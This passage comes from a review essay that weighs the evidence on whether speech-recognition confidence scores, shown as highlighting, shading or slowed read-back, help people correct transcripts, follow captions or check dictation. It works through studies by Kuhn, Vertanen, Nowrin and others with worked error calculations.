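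Speechmatics and Google both have a recall of 50%, but they would leave the corrector with very different amounts of work. Per 100 words, ignoring deletions, Speechmatics would produce about 2.5 marked errors, 2.6 false alarms and 2.5 unmarked errors. Google would produce 12 marked errors, 17 false alarms and 12 unmarked errors. Speechmatics' scores were also much more informative. Marks placed at random would have a precision equal to the error rate, so Speechmatics' marks were about ten times as precise as random ones, while Google's were less than twice as precise.

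Precision is low mainly because correct words greatly outnumber errors. Amazon's recogniser gave a randomly chosen correct word a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time. At its best thresholds, it would mark only about 1 correct word in 22, but with 92 correct words for every 8 errors, it would still mark nearly as many correct words as errors.

A Russian test of Whisper gave a similar result. In *Pisets*, Bondarenko, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) tested a transcription system for scientists and journalists on seven lectures of 20 to 40 minutes. Marking the 5% of words with the lowest scores caught 35% of the errors, not counting omitted words. If about 7 in 100 words in the transcript were wrong, which would fit the system's WER of about 9%, about half of the marked words were errors.

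Bondarenko and colleagues also tried marking words on which two transcripts disagreed, much as double keying does. They compared Whisper's transcript with one from a weaker recogniser, and with Whisper's transcript of a copy of the recording stretched by a third. Neither comparison consistently did better than Whisper's confidence scores, although seven lectures may be too few to reveal a modest advantage.

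### Why scores describe a transcript better than a word

In the nine-recogniser test, a transcript's average confidence was a fairly good guide to its WER, with rank correlations ranging from −0.42 for AssemblyAI to −0.88 for IBM. The correlation between a single word's score and whether the word was right was weaker, from 0.27 for AssemblyAI to 0.54 for Deepgram. These are different kinds of statistics, so their sizes are not strictly comparable, but there are good reasons to expect such a gap.

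Suppose a recogniser gives every word in a quiet recording a score of 0.95 and every word in a noisy one 0.80. The scores show which transcript is worse but not where its errors are. Real scores are less uniform, but noise, a strong accent or a distant microphone can lower the scores of both right and wrong words.

Averaging also removes much of the random variation in whether individual words are correct. If a score is perfectly calibrated, its correlation with correctness equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the standard deviation of correctness. At an error rate of 8%, correctness (1 for a right word, 0 for a wrong one) has a standard deviation of √(0.08 × 0.92), or 0.27. If most scores are close together, with a standard deviation of 0.12, the correlation is only 0.12/0.27, or 0.44, even though the scores are perfectly calibrated.

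For a transcript of 466 words, the average length in the dataset, chance moves the WER by only about 0.27/√466, or 1.3 percentage points. If the underlying error rates of different recordings vary by 5 points, the correlation between average confidence and WER could be as high as 5/√(5² + 1.3²), or 0.97. Errors tend to cluster, which would lower the correlation somewhat. Average confidence may therefore help an organisation decide which transcripts need a full review, even where the scores for individual words are too weak to show a corrector where the errors are.

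### The 7,489 missing words

The word pairs included 7,489 deletions. Kuhn and colleagues left these deletions out of the precision and recall figures because a deleted word has no score.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The 810 transcripts cover about 377,000 spoken words, and the nine recognisers had an average WER of 11%, which gives about 41,500 errors. Deletions therefore made up about 18% of all errors, close to the 19% in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment. Counting deletions as unmarked errors lowers average recall from 52% to about 43%.

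Readers may still find other clues to a missing word. Bondarenko and colleagues entered their system in Total Dictation, an annual Russian event in which thousands of people write down a text read aloud. The system dropped eight words at the ends of sentences, each time also leaving out the full stop but still capitalising the next sentence. A careful reader could notice the missing full stop, although no confidence score pointed to it.

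### Correcting a transcript while the recording plays

For the user study, Kuhn and colleagues recruited 36 native German speakers, all students or researchers. Each corrected three Whisper transcripts with a WER of 5.5–6.3%. Editing began when the recording started, and participants could not replay any of it. The editor highlighted the current word and showed the participant's changes in bold.

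Each person worked once without marks, once with about 4% of the words marked, and once with 13–21% marked. The transcripts always came in the same order, while the order of the three editors varied. Before starting, participants learned that a marked word could be right and an unmarked one wrong. These were the results:

| | No marks | About 4% marked | 13–21% marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in WER | 47% | 48% | 45% |
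| Odds that a marked error was edited, relative to an unmarked one | – | 2.64 | 1.31 |
| Quality of the transcript (1–7) | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Efficiency of the editor (−3 to 3) | 1.47 | 1.51 | 1.41 |
| Number of marks (1 = far too few, 7 = far too many) | – | 4.2 | 5.3 |
| Correctness of marks (1–7) | – | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Usefulness of marks (1 = very irritating, 7 = very helpful) | – | 4.1 | 3.3 |

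The differences in WER reduction could easily be due to chance (*p* = .767). Kuhn and colleagues report standard deviations of 14 to 17 percentage points but no margin of error. If each person's results were unrelated across conditions, the 95% interval for the effect of marking, compared with no marks, would run from about 6 points worse to 8 points better for sparse marking, and from about 10 points worse to 6 points better for heavy marking.

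An average-length transcript would have about 28 errors, so an 8-point gain would mean correcting about two more. The results make a large benefit from sparse marking unlikely, but the study could have missed a small one. The 3-point gain in the share of errors that participants found in Vertanen and Kristensson's experiment is well within the interval.

### Did the marks draw people to the errors?

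Under sparse marking, the odds that someone edited a marked error were 2.64 times the odds for an unmarked one, with a 95% interval of 1.87 to 3.73. Kuhn and colleagues conclude that marks drew attention as long as there were not too many. This is plausible, but the odds ratio compares different errors in the same transcripts, and low-scoring errors might have been easier to notice even without a mark.

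Some rough numbers illustrate the problem. Suppose the marks covered a third of the errors, which is about what a 4% marking rate would give if half the marks were right. An odds ratio of 2.64 and an overall correction rate of 48% would then mean that participants corrected about 64% of the marked errors and 40% of the unmarked ones. Without marks, they corrected about 47% of all errors. Two quite different effects would fit these figures:

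| | Marked errors corrected | Unmarked errors corrected | All errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks shift attention: without marks | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Marks shift attention: with marks | 64% | 40% | 48% |
| Marks have almost no effect: without marks | 63% | 39% | 47% |
| Marks have almost no effect: with marks | 64% | 40% | 48% |

In the first case, the marks help with some errors and lead people to miss others. In the second, the marked errors are easier to begin with. Telling the two apart would require knowing how often participants without marks corrected the errors the editor would have marked. Vertanen and Kristensson made this comparison in 2008 and found no difference in difficulty, but their participants were checking their own dictation.

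The editor in the German study recorded every change, so the data should allow the same comparison, but the published analysis does not show whether participants found fewer unmarked errors when marks were visible. The warning that unmarked words could be wrong may have limited any such effect.

### Too many marks

Under heavy marking, the odds ratio fell from 2.64 to 1.31, with an interval of 0.84 to 2.03 that includes 1, or no difference. The drop is probably not due to chance. The first odds ratio is about twice the second, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.2 to 3.5 times if the two sets of edits are treated as independent.

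One explanation is that people stopped paying attention to the marks. An editor that marks 13–21% of the words shows 60 to 100 marks in a transcript of average length, or one every two or three seconds of speech. Most of them must be false alarms, because with a WER of about 6%, precision could be at most about one half on the least heavily marked transcript and one third on the most heavily marked one, even if every error were marked.

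The threshold also changed which errors were marked. Sparse marking used thresholds between 0.70 and 0.88, and heavy marking used 0.99. Errors with scores between the sparse and heavy thresholds were marked only in the heavy condition. If those errors were unusually hard to notice, the odds ratio would have fallen even if people took every mark as seriously as before.

The ratings support the first explanation. Participants judged heavy marking significantly more excessive, less correct and less useful than sparse marking. Of the 16 people who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they ignored them after a while. Three said they had been optimistic about the marks before trying them. Endo and colleagues had expected their model to break down once an editor highlighted 35% of the correct words, but participants here objected at a much lower percentage.

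Opinions of sparse marking were more neutral than favourable. Its usefulness rating of 4.1 is almost exactly at the midpoint of the scale, and its correctness rating of 3.6 is slightly below. In the published counts, 16 participants preferred no marks, 18 sparse marking and 4 heavy marking, while 2 had no preference. These add up to 40, but only 36 people took part, so at least one count is wrong or some people gave more than one answer. Heavy marking was clearly unpopular either way, but the counts do not establish a preference between sparse marking and none.

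### What live correction can test

Live correction leaves little time to use the marks, which may shorten the search for errors but not the typing. Endo and colleagues estimate that moving to a wrong word and retyping it takes 5 seconds. At that rate, fixing 28 errors takes 140 of the recording's 180 seconds and leaves 40 seconds to read 466 words.

Other people correcting live transcripts had the same difficulty. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that groups working together lowered the WER from 9.3% to 6.2%, so two thirds of the error rate remained. Fifteen participants said they had trouble following the video again after making a correction.

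Participants may also have needed the marks less because the editor highlighted each word as the speaker said it, so they could compare sound and text directly. Someone who can pause and replay the recording could instead use a mark as a cue to listen again to a doubtful word.

Kuhn and colleagues chose live editing so that differences in effort between participants would not hide the effect of the marks. They expect marking to be ineffective in ordinary correction too, because the confidence scores are no better there. This is reasonable, but their experiment did not test it. The experiment also used only three transcripts, all in German and from one recogniser, so an unusual mix of errors in one of them could have affected the results.

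### Adding the text to the scores

*RED-ACE* (Gekhman, Zverinski and colleagues, 2022) detects errors by combining confidence scores with BERT, a language model that Google trained on large amounts of written text. It sorts the scores into a few bins and learns a list of numbers for each bin. It then adds the list for each word's bin to BERT's representation of that word, and the combined model labels the word right or wrong. The model learned from millions of words of machine-transcribed audiobooks in which the errors were known.

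On clearly recorded audiobooks, Google's recogniser got 9.4% of its output words wrong. The last two columns convert the results to counts per 100 words:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Marked errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores alone | 43% | 52% | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| Text alone | 78% | 59% | 5.5 | 1.6 |
| Marked by either | 68% | 63% | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| RED-ACE | 82% | 61% | 5.7 | 1.3 |

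The confidence scores alone did about as well as those in the 2025 test of nine recognisers. RED-ACE cut false alarms by four fifths but found less than one additional error per 100 words. Correctors would therefore make many fewer useless checks, but nearly four in ten errors would still be unmarked. Most of the improvement came from the text, since BERT did nearly as well without the scores.

RED-ACE does not flag a word missing between two correct ones. If a recogniser transcribes "a very big cat" as "a big cat", every word in the output is correct, so the detector marks nothing. It can mark "small" if the output is "a small cat".

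Gekhman and colleagues did not test their marks with correctors, and the marks may be less useful than their high precision suggests. A detector that relies heavily on the text should do best on words that look wrong in their sentence, which a careful reader might notice anyway. Correctors need marks more on errors that look plausible.

Fluent errors are much harder to detect from the text. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) studied hallucinations, passages Whisper writes that correspond to nothing in the recording. Human annotators found them in about a quarter of 3,611 utterances from company earnings calls. A detector that compared Whisper's output with the correct transcript reached an F1 score of 63%. A corrector would not have that transcript, and without it a similar detector reached 38% and Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google language model, reached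 33%.

A language model that corrects text without the recording can also introduce errors. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, to correct its own transcripts. It introduced errors into 13–32% of the correct transcripts when it didn't have the audio, and 1–3% when it did. In one case without the audio, it changed "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

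Access to the recording also helped Gemini correct another recogniser's mistakes. For example, Whisper wrote "see you soon" for "seizure", and Gemini corrected this only when it had the audio. However, the text-only version was told not to make some of the changes that the version with audio could make, so the difference is not entirely due to the audio.

### Scores from inside the recogniser

Other recent detectors use more than the recogniser's final probabilities. Jasiński and colleagues trained a network on the internal activity of Whisper's decoder, the part that produces the text. On the test recordings, it detected hallucinations with a precision of 58% and a recall of 67%, without needing the correct transcript. Its F1 score was 62%, compared with 24% for a detector using only the values that Whisper itself checks for possible problems.

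It flags a whole utterance, though, so the corrector still has to find the invented words. The 12% of hallucinations missed by every method compared were almost all single short words such as "was" or "the".

In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation*, Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues (2025) turned a copy of Whisper into a checker that takes a recording and its finished transcript and gives each word a new confidence score. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. This rose from 0.20 with ordinary scores to 0.64 on clear audiobooks, and from 0.53 to 0.81 on recordings of dinner parties. The checker had not been trained on either kind of recording.

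The improvement was smaller elsewhere. On European Parliament speeches, the area rose from 0.22 to 0.42. Aggarwal and colleagues do not give precision and recall at a particular threshold, so the number of marks can't be calculated from their results. The best version also requires running a second large model over every recording.

As in Huo and colleagues' test, better calibration did not always mean that scores separated right words from wrong ones better. Jia and Van hamme trained a small model that cut the largest gap between confidence and accuracy on clear audiobooks from 18 to 8 percentage points. But it also lowered the chance that a correct word outscored a wrong one, from 93% to 90%. On a harder collection of volunteers' recordings, this chance rose from 79% to 89% when they trained the model on similar recordings.

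Training material mattered even more in *Proactive for Uncertainty*, by Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026). They trained separate detectors for words that noise had obscured and for words that the recogniser heard clearly but did not know, such as names and technical terms. They then compared these detectors with confidence scores, setting the thresholds so that both marked nearly the same share of correct words:

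| Recordings | Correct words marked | Recall, confidence scores | Recall, new detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial calls | 4.0% | 24% | 58% |
| English with various accents | 1.1% | 13% | 39% |
| Newspaper text read aloud (new) | 0.7% | 7% | 30% |
| GigaSpeech, a mixed collection (new) | 5.4% | 26% | 30% |

The detectors were trained on other recordings of the first two kinds but on none of the last two. They more than doubled recall on financial calls but raised it by only 4 points on GigaSpeech. If about 15% of the GigaSpeech words were wrong, the new detectors' precision was about 50%, no better than that of ordinary confidence scores in the nine-recogniser test. On another new set of recordings, of spoken requests to an assistant, the detectors found 44% of the errors, while confidence scores found 75%.

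Peng and colleagues also built a deletion detector, which searches the audio for speech that produced no word in the transcript. It found 63% of the missing words when parts of the recording had dropped out, but only about 22% in noisy recordings. On GigaSpeech it found 23% and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the places where nothing was missing. An editor could use the detector to mark gaps, but in a text with 2 missing words per 100, it would raise roughly seven false alarms for every missing word it found.

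Their system uses the marks to ask the speaker a question instead of showing the marks to a corrector. It may ask the speaker to repeat words obscured by noise or to spell an unfamiliar name. After three rounds of questions, the WER on noisy financial calls fell from 17.6% to 12.1%. A language model and a synthetic voice played the speaker, so the tests did not measure how well real people would answer. The method also requires a speaker who is available to answer, which someone correcting a recorded lecture does not have.

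## Captions and spoken read-back: the same scores used for reading and listening

Many people read or hear speech-recognition output without correcting it. A deaf person reads captions during a meeting, a student skims the transcript of a talk, and a driver listens as a phone reads back a dictated message. They need to understand the text or notice that it is wrong, usually while the conversation or recording carries on.

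### Flagging doubtful words or fading them

Someone correcting a transcript needs the doubtful words to stand out. For a reader who only wants the gist, a program can fade those words, as AT&T's voicemail editor did, or put the more reliable words in bold.

Both designs use the same scores, but a false alarm does more harm to a reader than to a corrector. The corrector only has to check the word, while a reader who skips it loses part of the message.

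In the invented 100-word transcript with 8 errors, a reader who skipped every faded word would get these results:

| Threshold | Words skipped | Correct words lost | Errors among the words read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 5 of 96 (5.2%) |
| 0.70 | 10 | 5 | 3 of 90 (3.3%) |
| 0.95 | 25 | 18 | 1 of 75 (1.3%) |

At a threshold of 0.95, the remaining text is nearly free of errors, but a fifth of the correct words are missing. A skimming reader may therefore want a lower threshold than a corrector, who can tolerate more false alarms.

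### Dimmed words beside fast speech

*Improving Speech Playback Using Time-Compression and Speech Recognition* (Vemuri, DeCamp and colleagues, 2004) tested fading on people trying to get through recordings quickly. The 34 participants heard 38 clips from conference talks, each about 20 seconds long at normal speed. The clips played at up to 3.5 times that speed, without the usual rise in pitch. After each clip, participants answered simple factual questions about it.

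During each clip, the screen showed one of five things: a perfect transcript, the recogniser's transcript with shading, the same transcript without shading, a transcript of some other recording, or only a row of dots. The shaded version appeared on a black background, with each word's brightness proportional to its score, so doubtful words were dimmer. The recogniser's word error rate averaged 42%.

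These are the shares of questions answered correctly. The last two columns average the published results over slower and faster playback:

| Transcript on screen | All speeds | Up to 2.25 times normal | 2.5 times normal or faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 68% | 80% | 57% |
| Recogniser's, shaded | 62% | 82% | 43% |
| Recogniser's, unshaded | 57% | 71% | 46% |
| From another recording | 48% | 76% | 23% |
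| None | 47% | 71% | 27% |

The recogniser's transcript helped people follow fast speech even though it was often wrong. The 5-point difference between the shaded and unshaded versions was not significant. If the roughly 260 answers per version are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points worse with shading to 13 points better.

Shading had an 11-point advantage at lower speeds, but people also did 5 points better at those speeds with a transcript of the wrong recording than with the unshaded transcript of the right one. Differences of this size can evidently arise by chance. Vemuri and colleagues also found that the unshaded version did significantly worse than a perfect transcript while the shaded version did not, which they took as a hint that shading has some use. The direct comparison of the two versions, which is the better test, was inconclusive.

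Some participants read for a few seconds, judged the transcript to be poor without needing the scores, and stopped reading. Several looked away from the screen to avoid the distraction. They could ignore the transcript because they could hear the recording, which many deaf caption readers cannot do.

### Captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers

Piquard-Kipffer, Mella and colleagues interviewed ten deaf adults for *Qualitative investigation of the display of speech recognition results* (2015). The participants played employees of a French do-it-yourself shop and read, without sound, what a customer had said. They rephrased each sentence so the interviewer could check their understanding. The display showed either doubtful words in red or words judged correct in bold.

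All ten participants preferred bold on the words judged correct, which they said gave them key words to work out the rest from. They made the same choice whether the marks were based on the recogniser's real scores or on the correct text, in which case the marks contained no mistakes. However, the two displays used different kinds of mark as well as marking different words, so some participants may simply have liked bold better than red.

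Eight of the ten participants also wanted the doubtful words spelled phonetically. The recogniser could turn "samedi" (Saturday) into "ça me dit" ("it's tempting"), which sounds the same in French. A phonetic spelling lets a reader who knows how French sounds recover the right word instead of being misled by the normal spelling of the wrong ones. The two who preferred normal spelling mainly used French Sign Language and did not feel familiar enough with French sounds to use the phonetic version.

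Kuhn and colleagues cite this study as evidence that highlighting correct words improved comprehension, but the study reports only preferences and comments, not comprehension scores for the different displays. The interviews also revealed a danger in marking words as reliable, since all participants found it hard to remember that the marks could be wrong, particularly when a sentence made sense in the situation.

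Shiver (2013), in *Improving Deaf Accessibility to Web-based Multimedia*, did measure comprehension. In an online study, 95 deaf and hard-of-hearing people watched four invented news reports without sound and answered questions about them. In the shaded captions, white meant full confidence and darker text meant less. The results were as follows:

| Captions | WER | Story | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
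| Recogniser's, shaded | 20% | Bear sightings | 71% |
| Recogniser's, unshaded | 12% | Eagles | 69% |
| None | – | Mushrooms | 56% |
| Manual | 0% | Antarctica | 62% |

The difference between shaded and unshaded captions was not significant, and it is impossible to interpret with any confidence because each kind of caption always came with its own story. The shaded captions had more errors, but their story may have had easier questions. Participants scored lower with perfect captions than with faulty ones, so the stories, or fatigue by the fourth video, probably affected the scores considerably. Participants got more than half of the answers right without sound or captions, presumably by lip-reading, guessing or using what they already knew.

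Shiver and Wolfe (2015) report in *Evaluating Alternatives for Better Deaf Accessibility to Selected Web-Based Multimedia* that 68 of the 95 participants disagreed that the shading had helped them understand, but 73 said they would want such a feature. Participants may have hoped for a better version of it, or liked the idea of seeing the recogniser's uncertainty more than the experience.

The same thing happened in a larger study of preferences. Berke, Caulfield and Huenerfauth (2017), in *Deaf and Hard-of-Hearing Perspectives on Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition*, showed videos of simulated one-on-one business meetings with captions that had a WER of 23%. They had first piloted 12 styles, including changes of size and colour, shades of grey, and deleting uncertain words. *Making the Best of Imperfect Automatic Speech Recognition for Captioning One-on-One Meetings* (Berke, Kafle and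 colleagues, 2017) reports that the pilot, with 21 deaf or hard-of-hearing students and 11 hearing ones, found no significant differences.

In the main study, 107 deaf and hard-of-hearing people compared plain captions with captions that marked uncertain words with italics, underlining, or bold yellow text. Participants had expressed interest in the idea, but after trying it they significantly preferred plain captions to each marked style, and 86% ranked plain captions first. Their most common complaint was distraction. Someone in a meeting already has to divide their attention between the captions and the other person, and a change in a word's appearance draws their eyes back to the captions.

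Participants also thought the marked captions were less accurate, although the error rates were identical. Berke and colleagues treat this as a possible loss of trust. It could equally have been a useful correction, since nearly a quarter of the words were wrong and plain captions include no warning of errors. Some participants said the marks made them more aware of errors. The study did not establish which impression was more accurate.

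All three marked styles in this study flagged the doubtful words, so the result fits the French interviews, in which everyone chose bold on reliable words over red on doubtful ones. But the French participants weren't offered a plain version in that comparison, so they may have preferred bold to red without wanting either. The high error rate probably also made flagging worse. If half the marked words were errors and half the errors were marked, more than one word in five would have been marked, about as many as in the heavy marking that irritated the German correctors.

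Captions can also emphasise words by importance instead of confidence. Kafle, Yeung and Huenerfauth found that deaf and hard-of-hearing users preferred captions with 5–15% of the words underlined as important, and were interested in having this for recorded lectures. Underlining could help readers find the key words that the French participants looked for, without putting most of the text in bold, but it would not show whether a key word was itself an error.

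### Slowing the voice when the recogniser is unsure

The most encouraging result comes from Nowrin and Vertanen's study of people checking dictation by ear alone, as someone might do with a smart speaker or while driving. This is difficult even for experienced listeners. They cite one study in which sighted people missed about half of the recognition errors in synthetic speech at 200 words per minute, and another in which blind people, who had much more practice with synthetic voices, identified only 42% of errors.

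The 48 online participants were sighted native speakers of English. Each recorded 40 short sentences taken from Twitter, half of which contained an unusual word such as a name or an abbreviation. Google's recogniser transcribed the recordings with a word error rate of 15%, and a synthetic voice read each transcript back once. Participants then said whether it matched the original sentence and, if not, pointed out the errors.

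Everyone worked under four conditions, in an order that varied from person to person. Two of them used the recogniser's score for the whole sentence, with a threshold of 0.93:

| Condition | What participants heard | Sentences judged correctly | Time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Every sentence at 200 words per minute | 80% | 4.52 s |
| All slow | Every sentence at 140 words per minute | 76% | 5.43 s |
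| Uncertain slow | Sentences scoring below 0.93 at 140 words per minute, others at 200 | 85% | 4.85 s |
| Uncertain beep | A one-second beep before sentences scoring below 0.93, everything at 200 words per minute | 79% | 5.42 s |

Compared with slowing every sentence, slowing only the uncertain ones raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, a significant relative gain of 12% (*p* = .002), and took 11% less time. But few designers would slow every sentence, so the comparison with normal speed matters more. Compared with normal speed, slowing the uncertain sentences took 7% more time and raised accuracy by 5 points, which was not a significant difference (*p* = .1).

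That *p*-value includes a strict adjustment for comparing all pairs of conditions. The published standard deviations suggest an unadjusted 95% interval from about 0 to 10 points, if each person's results in the two conditions are treated as unrelated. Selective slowing probably helped a little, but the study is too small to confirm it.

Selective slowing also had the highest average on both kinds of sentence: 91% on ordinary sentences and 80% on those with an unusual word, compared with 85% and 76% at normal speed. The significance tests for these groups are hard to trust because they show a highly significant difference between normal speed and the beep on sentences with an unusual word, where the averages were 75.6% and 75.9%.

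"Accuracy" here includes recognising correct sentences as correct, so a rise of 12% does not mean that people found 12% more errors. The slow voice was also a strong clue in itself. In a pilot with 12 other people, the 0.93 threshold flagged 85% of the sentences with an error and 25% of the correct ones. If half the sentences had errors, someone who ignored the words and answered "wrong" whenever the voice slowed would be right 80% of the time, as often as people listening at normal speed.

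The beep gave the same warning, but accuracy stayed at 79%. Slowing every sentence gave people more time but did not help either. Selective slowing, which combined a warning with extra time to listen, gave the best result, although the difference between it and the beep was not significant.

### Errors in sentences that were not slowed

At the pilot's rates, if 50 of 100 sentences had errors, the program would slow about 42 of the wrong sentences and 13 of the correct ones, missing the other 8 or so wrong sentences and reading them at normal speed. In the main study, slowing every sentence added about 0.86 seconds to the average playback, and selective slowing added 0.45. This implies that the program slowed roughly half of the sentences, which is consistent with the pilot.

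Nowrin and Vertanen do not report whether people caught fewer errors in sentences read at normal speed. Overall accuracy was 85%, or 15 wrong answers in every 100, so participants could have missed all 8 of those sentences and still reached that figure. They could have paid less attention to unmarked errors, as participants in the 2008 underlining study may have done.

Each condition also had too few errors for a reliable comparison of how well participants located them. Across all four conditions, participants located 49% of the errors (62% of deletions, 49% of substitutions and 2% of insertions). They had to click a plus sign between two words to report an insertion, which may have contributed to the low figure for insertions. Even so, at least 86% of participants in every condition agreed that finding errors was easy.

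### Why sound may work differently

A reader can jump straight to a red word and skim the rest, but a listener hears every word in order, at a pace set by the computer. Slowing the speech for an uncertain sentence gives the listener more time to take it in, without leaving less time for the next one. Readers can already slow down whenever they want, so a mark only shows them where it may help.

The cue also covered a whole sentence, while most shading marks single words. Confidence scores are more accurate for longer stretches of speech than for individual words, but a sentence-level cue means the listener has to find the error within the sentence. Such a cue can also help with a missing word if the sentence's score is low.

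Spoken read-back can't reveal a homophone error. If someone dictates "flour" and the recogniser writes "flower", the voice reads back exactly what the speaker said, and slowing it down doesn't help. A reader might notice the mistake.

For programs that give each word a confidence score, Nowrin and Vertanen suggest reading individual suspect words in a different voice or repeating them. This would help listeners locate an error, but it would also divide each sentence into marked and unmarked words, as underlining does. They have not yet tested whether listeners would then pay less attention to the unmarked words.

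## Where the experiments agree and why they differ

The table below lists the experiments in which people checked or corrected a recogniser's text using confidence scores. Where it gives two results, the one after "against" is without marks.

| Study | Task | People | WER | Words marked | Speed with marks | Errors found with marks | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suhm and Myers, 2001 | Correcting own dictation by speech and pen | 15 | About 25% | About a quarter (estimate) | 15% slower, not significant | Not reported | A button that selects the next likely error |
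| Endo and colleagues, 2002 | Correcting planted errors | 10 | 10–19% | Varied, placed at random | 13% faster, significance not tested | Not measured, as people had to correct every error | Nothing |
| Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008 | Clicking on errors in own dictation | 16 | 8.5% | About 12% | 8% slower, not significant | 84% against 81%, not significant | Nothing |
| Luz and colleagues, 2008 | Correcting recordings of several speakers | Small trial | Not reported | Not reported | Slightly slower | Slightly more | The whole editor |
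| Valor Miró and colleagues, 2015 | Correcting own lectures | Lecturers, 40 videos | About 18% | 10–20% | 2.2 times the video's length against 5.2 | About half of all errors were among the marked words | Lecturers saw only the doubtful words |
| Sperber and colleagues, 2016 | Correcting doubtful passages of other people's talks | 9 | 21% | Every word, coloured by score | Negligible difference | 13.4% WER left against 13.1%, not significant | Coloured text moved in time with the audio |
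| Kuhn and colleagues, 2025 | Correcting another person's recording live | 36 | About 6% | 4% or 13–21% | Set by the recording | 48% or 45% against 47%, not significant | Nothing |
| Nowrin and Vertanen, 2024 | Listening to own dictation read back | 48 | 15% | About half of the sentences | 7% slower | 85% of sentences judged correctly against 80%, not significant | Slower speech gave more time to listen |

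No experiment showed that marks alone significantly raised the total share of errors people found. The only large time saving came from lecturers who left most of the transcript unchecked. Marks seemed to affect which errors people corrected, most clearly in the 2008 experiment.

Some of the disagreement about speed may be due to chance. The results from Suhm and Myers are compatible with anything from 40% slower to 10% faster, and in 2008 the time per paragraph could have risen by as much as 26% or fallen by as much as 10%. Endo and colleagues published no margin of error for their 13% gain. All three results could be compatible with a small saving or none. Suhm and Myers also mention anecdotal reports that developers of commercial dictation programs had tried confidence marks and gained nothing.

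### How many errors the marks must catch

If marks help people find some errors and lead them to miss others, the overall effect depends on how many errors fall into each group. Let *s* be the share of errors that are marked, *g* the gain in finding marked errors and *l* the loss on unmarked ones, both in percentage points. The change in the share of all errors found is

*s* × *g* − (1 − *s*) × *l*

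Marks break even when the share of errors they cover, *s*, equals *l* / (*g* + *l*), where *g* is the gain on marked errors and *l* is the loss on unmarked ones. The 2008 estimates put both *g* and *l* at about 11 points, so the break-even share is one half. The underlining covered about 62% of the errors, enough for a small gain.

The nine recognisers in the 2025 test marked between 36% and 64% of the errors. With the 2008 values of *g* and *l*, that gives a change of between −3 and +3 points, which is less than one error either way in a transcript with 28 errors.

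Including deletion errors makes the forecast slightly worse. The 2025 figures leave out these errors, which made up about 18% of all errors. If an editor can't mark any of them, the share of errors marked falls to between 30% and 52%, and the forecast change falls to between −4.5 and +0.5 points.

Experiments of this size could not detect such small effects. With 16 people and the spread of results seen in 2008, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 points. Detecting 3 points would take about 160 people. Results varied more in the 2025 study, so an experiment with that much variation might need as many as 400.

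The least certain number in the formula is *l*. The 2008 results are compatible with no loss at all and with a loss of more than 20 points. Keeping *g* at 11 gives these changes in the share of errors found:

| Loss on unmarked errors | Share that must be marked to break even | 36% marked | 50% marked | 64% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | None | +4.0 | +5.5 | +7.0 |
| 11 points | 50% | −3.1 | 0 | +3.1 |
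| 20 points | 65% | −8.8 | −4.5 | −0.2 |

Even the weakest scores in the 2025 test would help if there were no loss, but a loss of 20 points would make even the best slightly harmful. The overall result from 2008 cannot show which of the three rows is right, because its margin of error covers them all. The gain is also uncertain. The 2008 range runs from 5 to 17 points, so with a loss of 11 points, the break-even share falls from 69% at the low end to 39% at the high end.

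Evidence from spelling and grammar checkers suggests that the loss can be real. In one experiment, 65 students at an American university edited a business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the checker on and 28 with it off. The letter contained five errors that Word flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out" for "roll-out", and five correct passages that it flagged by mistake. The checker helped students fix the flagged errors. But students with above-median verbal test scores left nearly twice as many unflagged errors with it on as with it off, and with it on they did no better on those errors than the weaker students. Both the stronger and weaker students also changed correct text because Word had flagged it. Everyone edited the same letter, so the unflagged errors were no harder for the students who used the checker. The loss may be a different size in transcripts, though, because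 Word also suggests corrections and most people have used it for years.

The break-even formula leaves out correct words that the corrector wrongly changes, and these could easily cancel a small gain. In the invented 100-word transcript with 8 errors, a gain of 3 points is about a quarter of an error. At a threshold of 0.70, that transcript has 5 false alarms, so a corrector who wrongly changed one false alarm in 20 would lose the whole gain.

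### Why correction gets no faster

Correction time has four parts: reading the text, checking marked errors, dismissing false alarms and repairing errors. The next table estimates each part for the same 100-word transcript, which has 5 marked errors and 3 unmarked ones. It uses the 2008 figure of 0.25 seconds to read each word and Endo and colleagues' figure of 5 seconds for each repair. The extra half-second for each marked word is a guess. For simplicity, the table also assumes that the corrector recognises every error on reading it.

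| | No marks | Marks, all text read | Marks, unmarked text skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 25 s | 25 s | 2.5 s |
| Checking marked errors | – | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Dismissing false alarms | – | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Repairing errors | 40 s | 40 s | 25 s |
| Total | 65 s | 70 s | 32.5 s |
| Errors left | 0 | 0 | 3 |

A corrector who still reads everything takes 5 seconds longer with marks. To make up for that, they would have to spend about a fifth less time on the 90 unmarked words, at the risk of missing errors there. Skipping the unmarked words halves the total time, but 15 of the seconds saved come from leaving three errors uncorrected.

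Repairs take up most of the time in the first two columns, and marks do nothing to shorten them. This makes any saving hard to see in an experiment that times the whole correction, especially if repairs are slow. Suhm and Myers modelled the time for a repair as

seconds per repair = (overhead + time to enter and recognise the word) / chance of success

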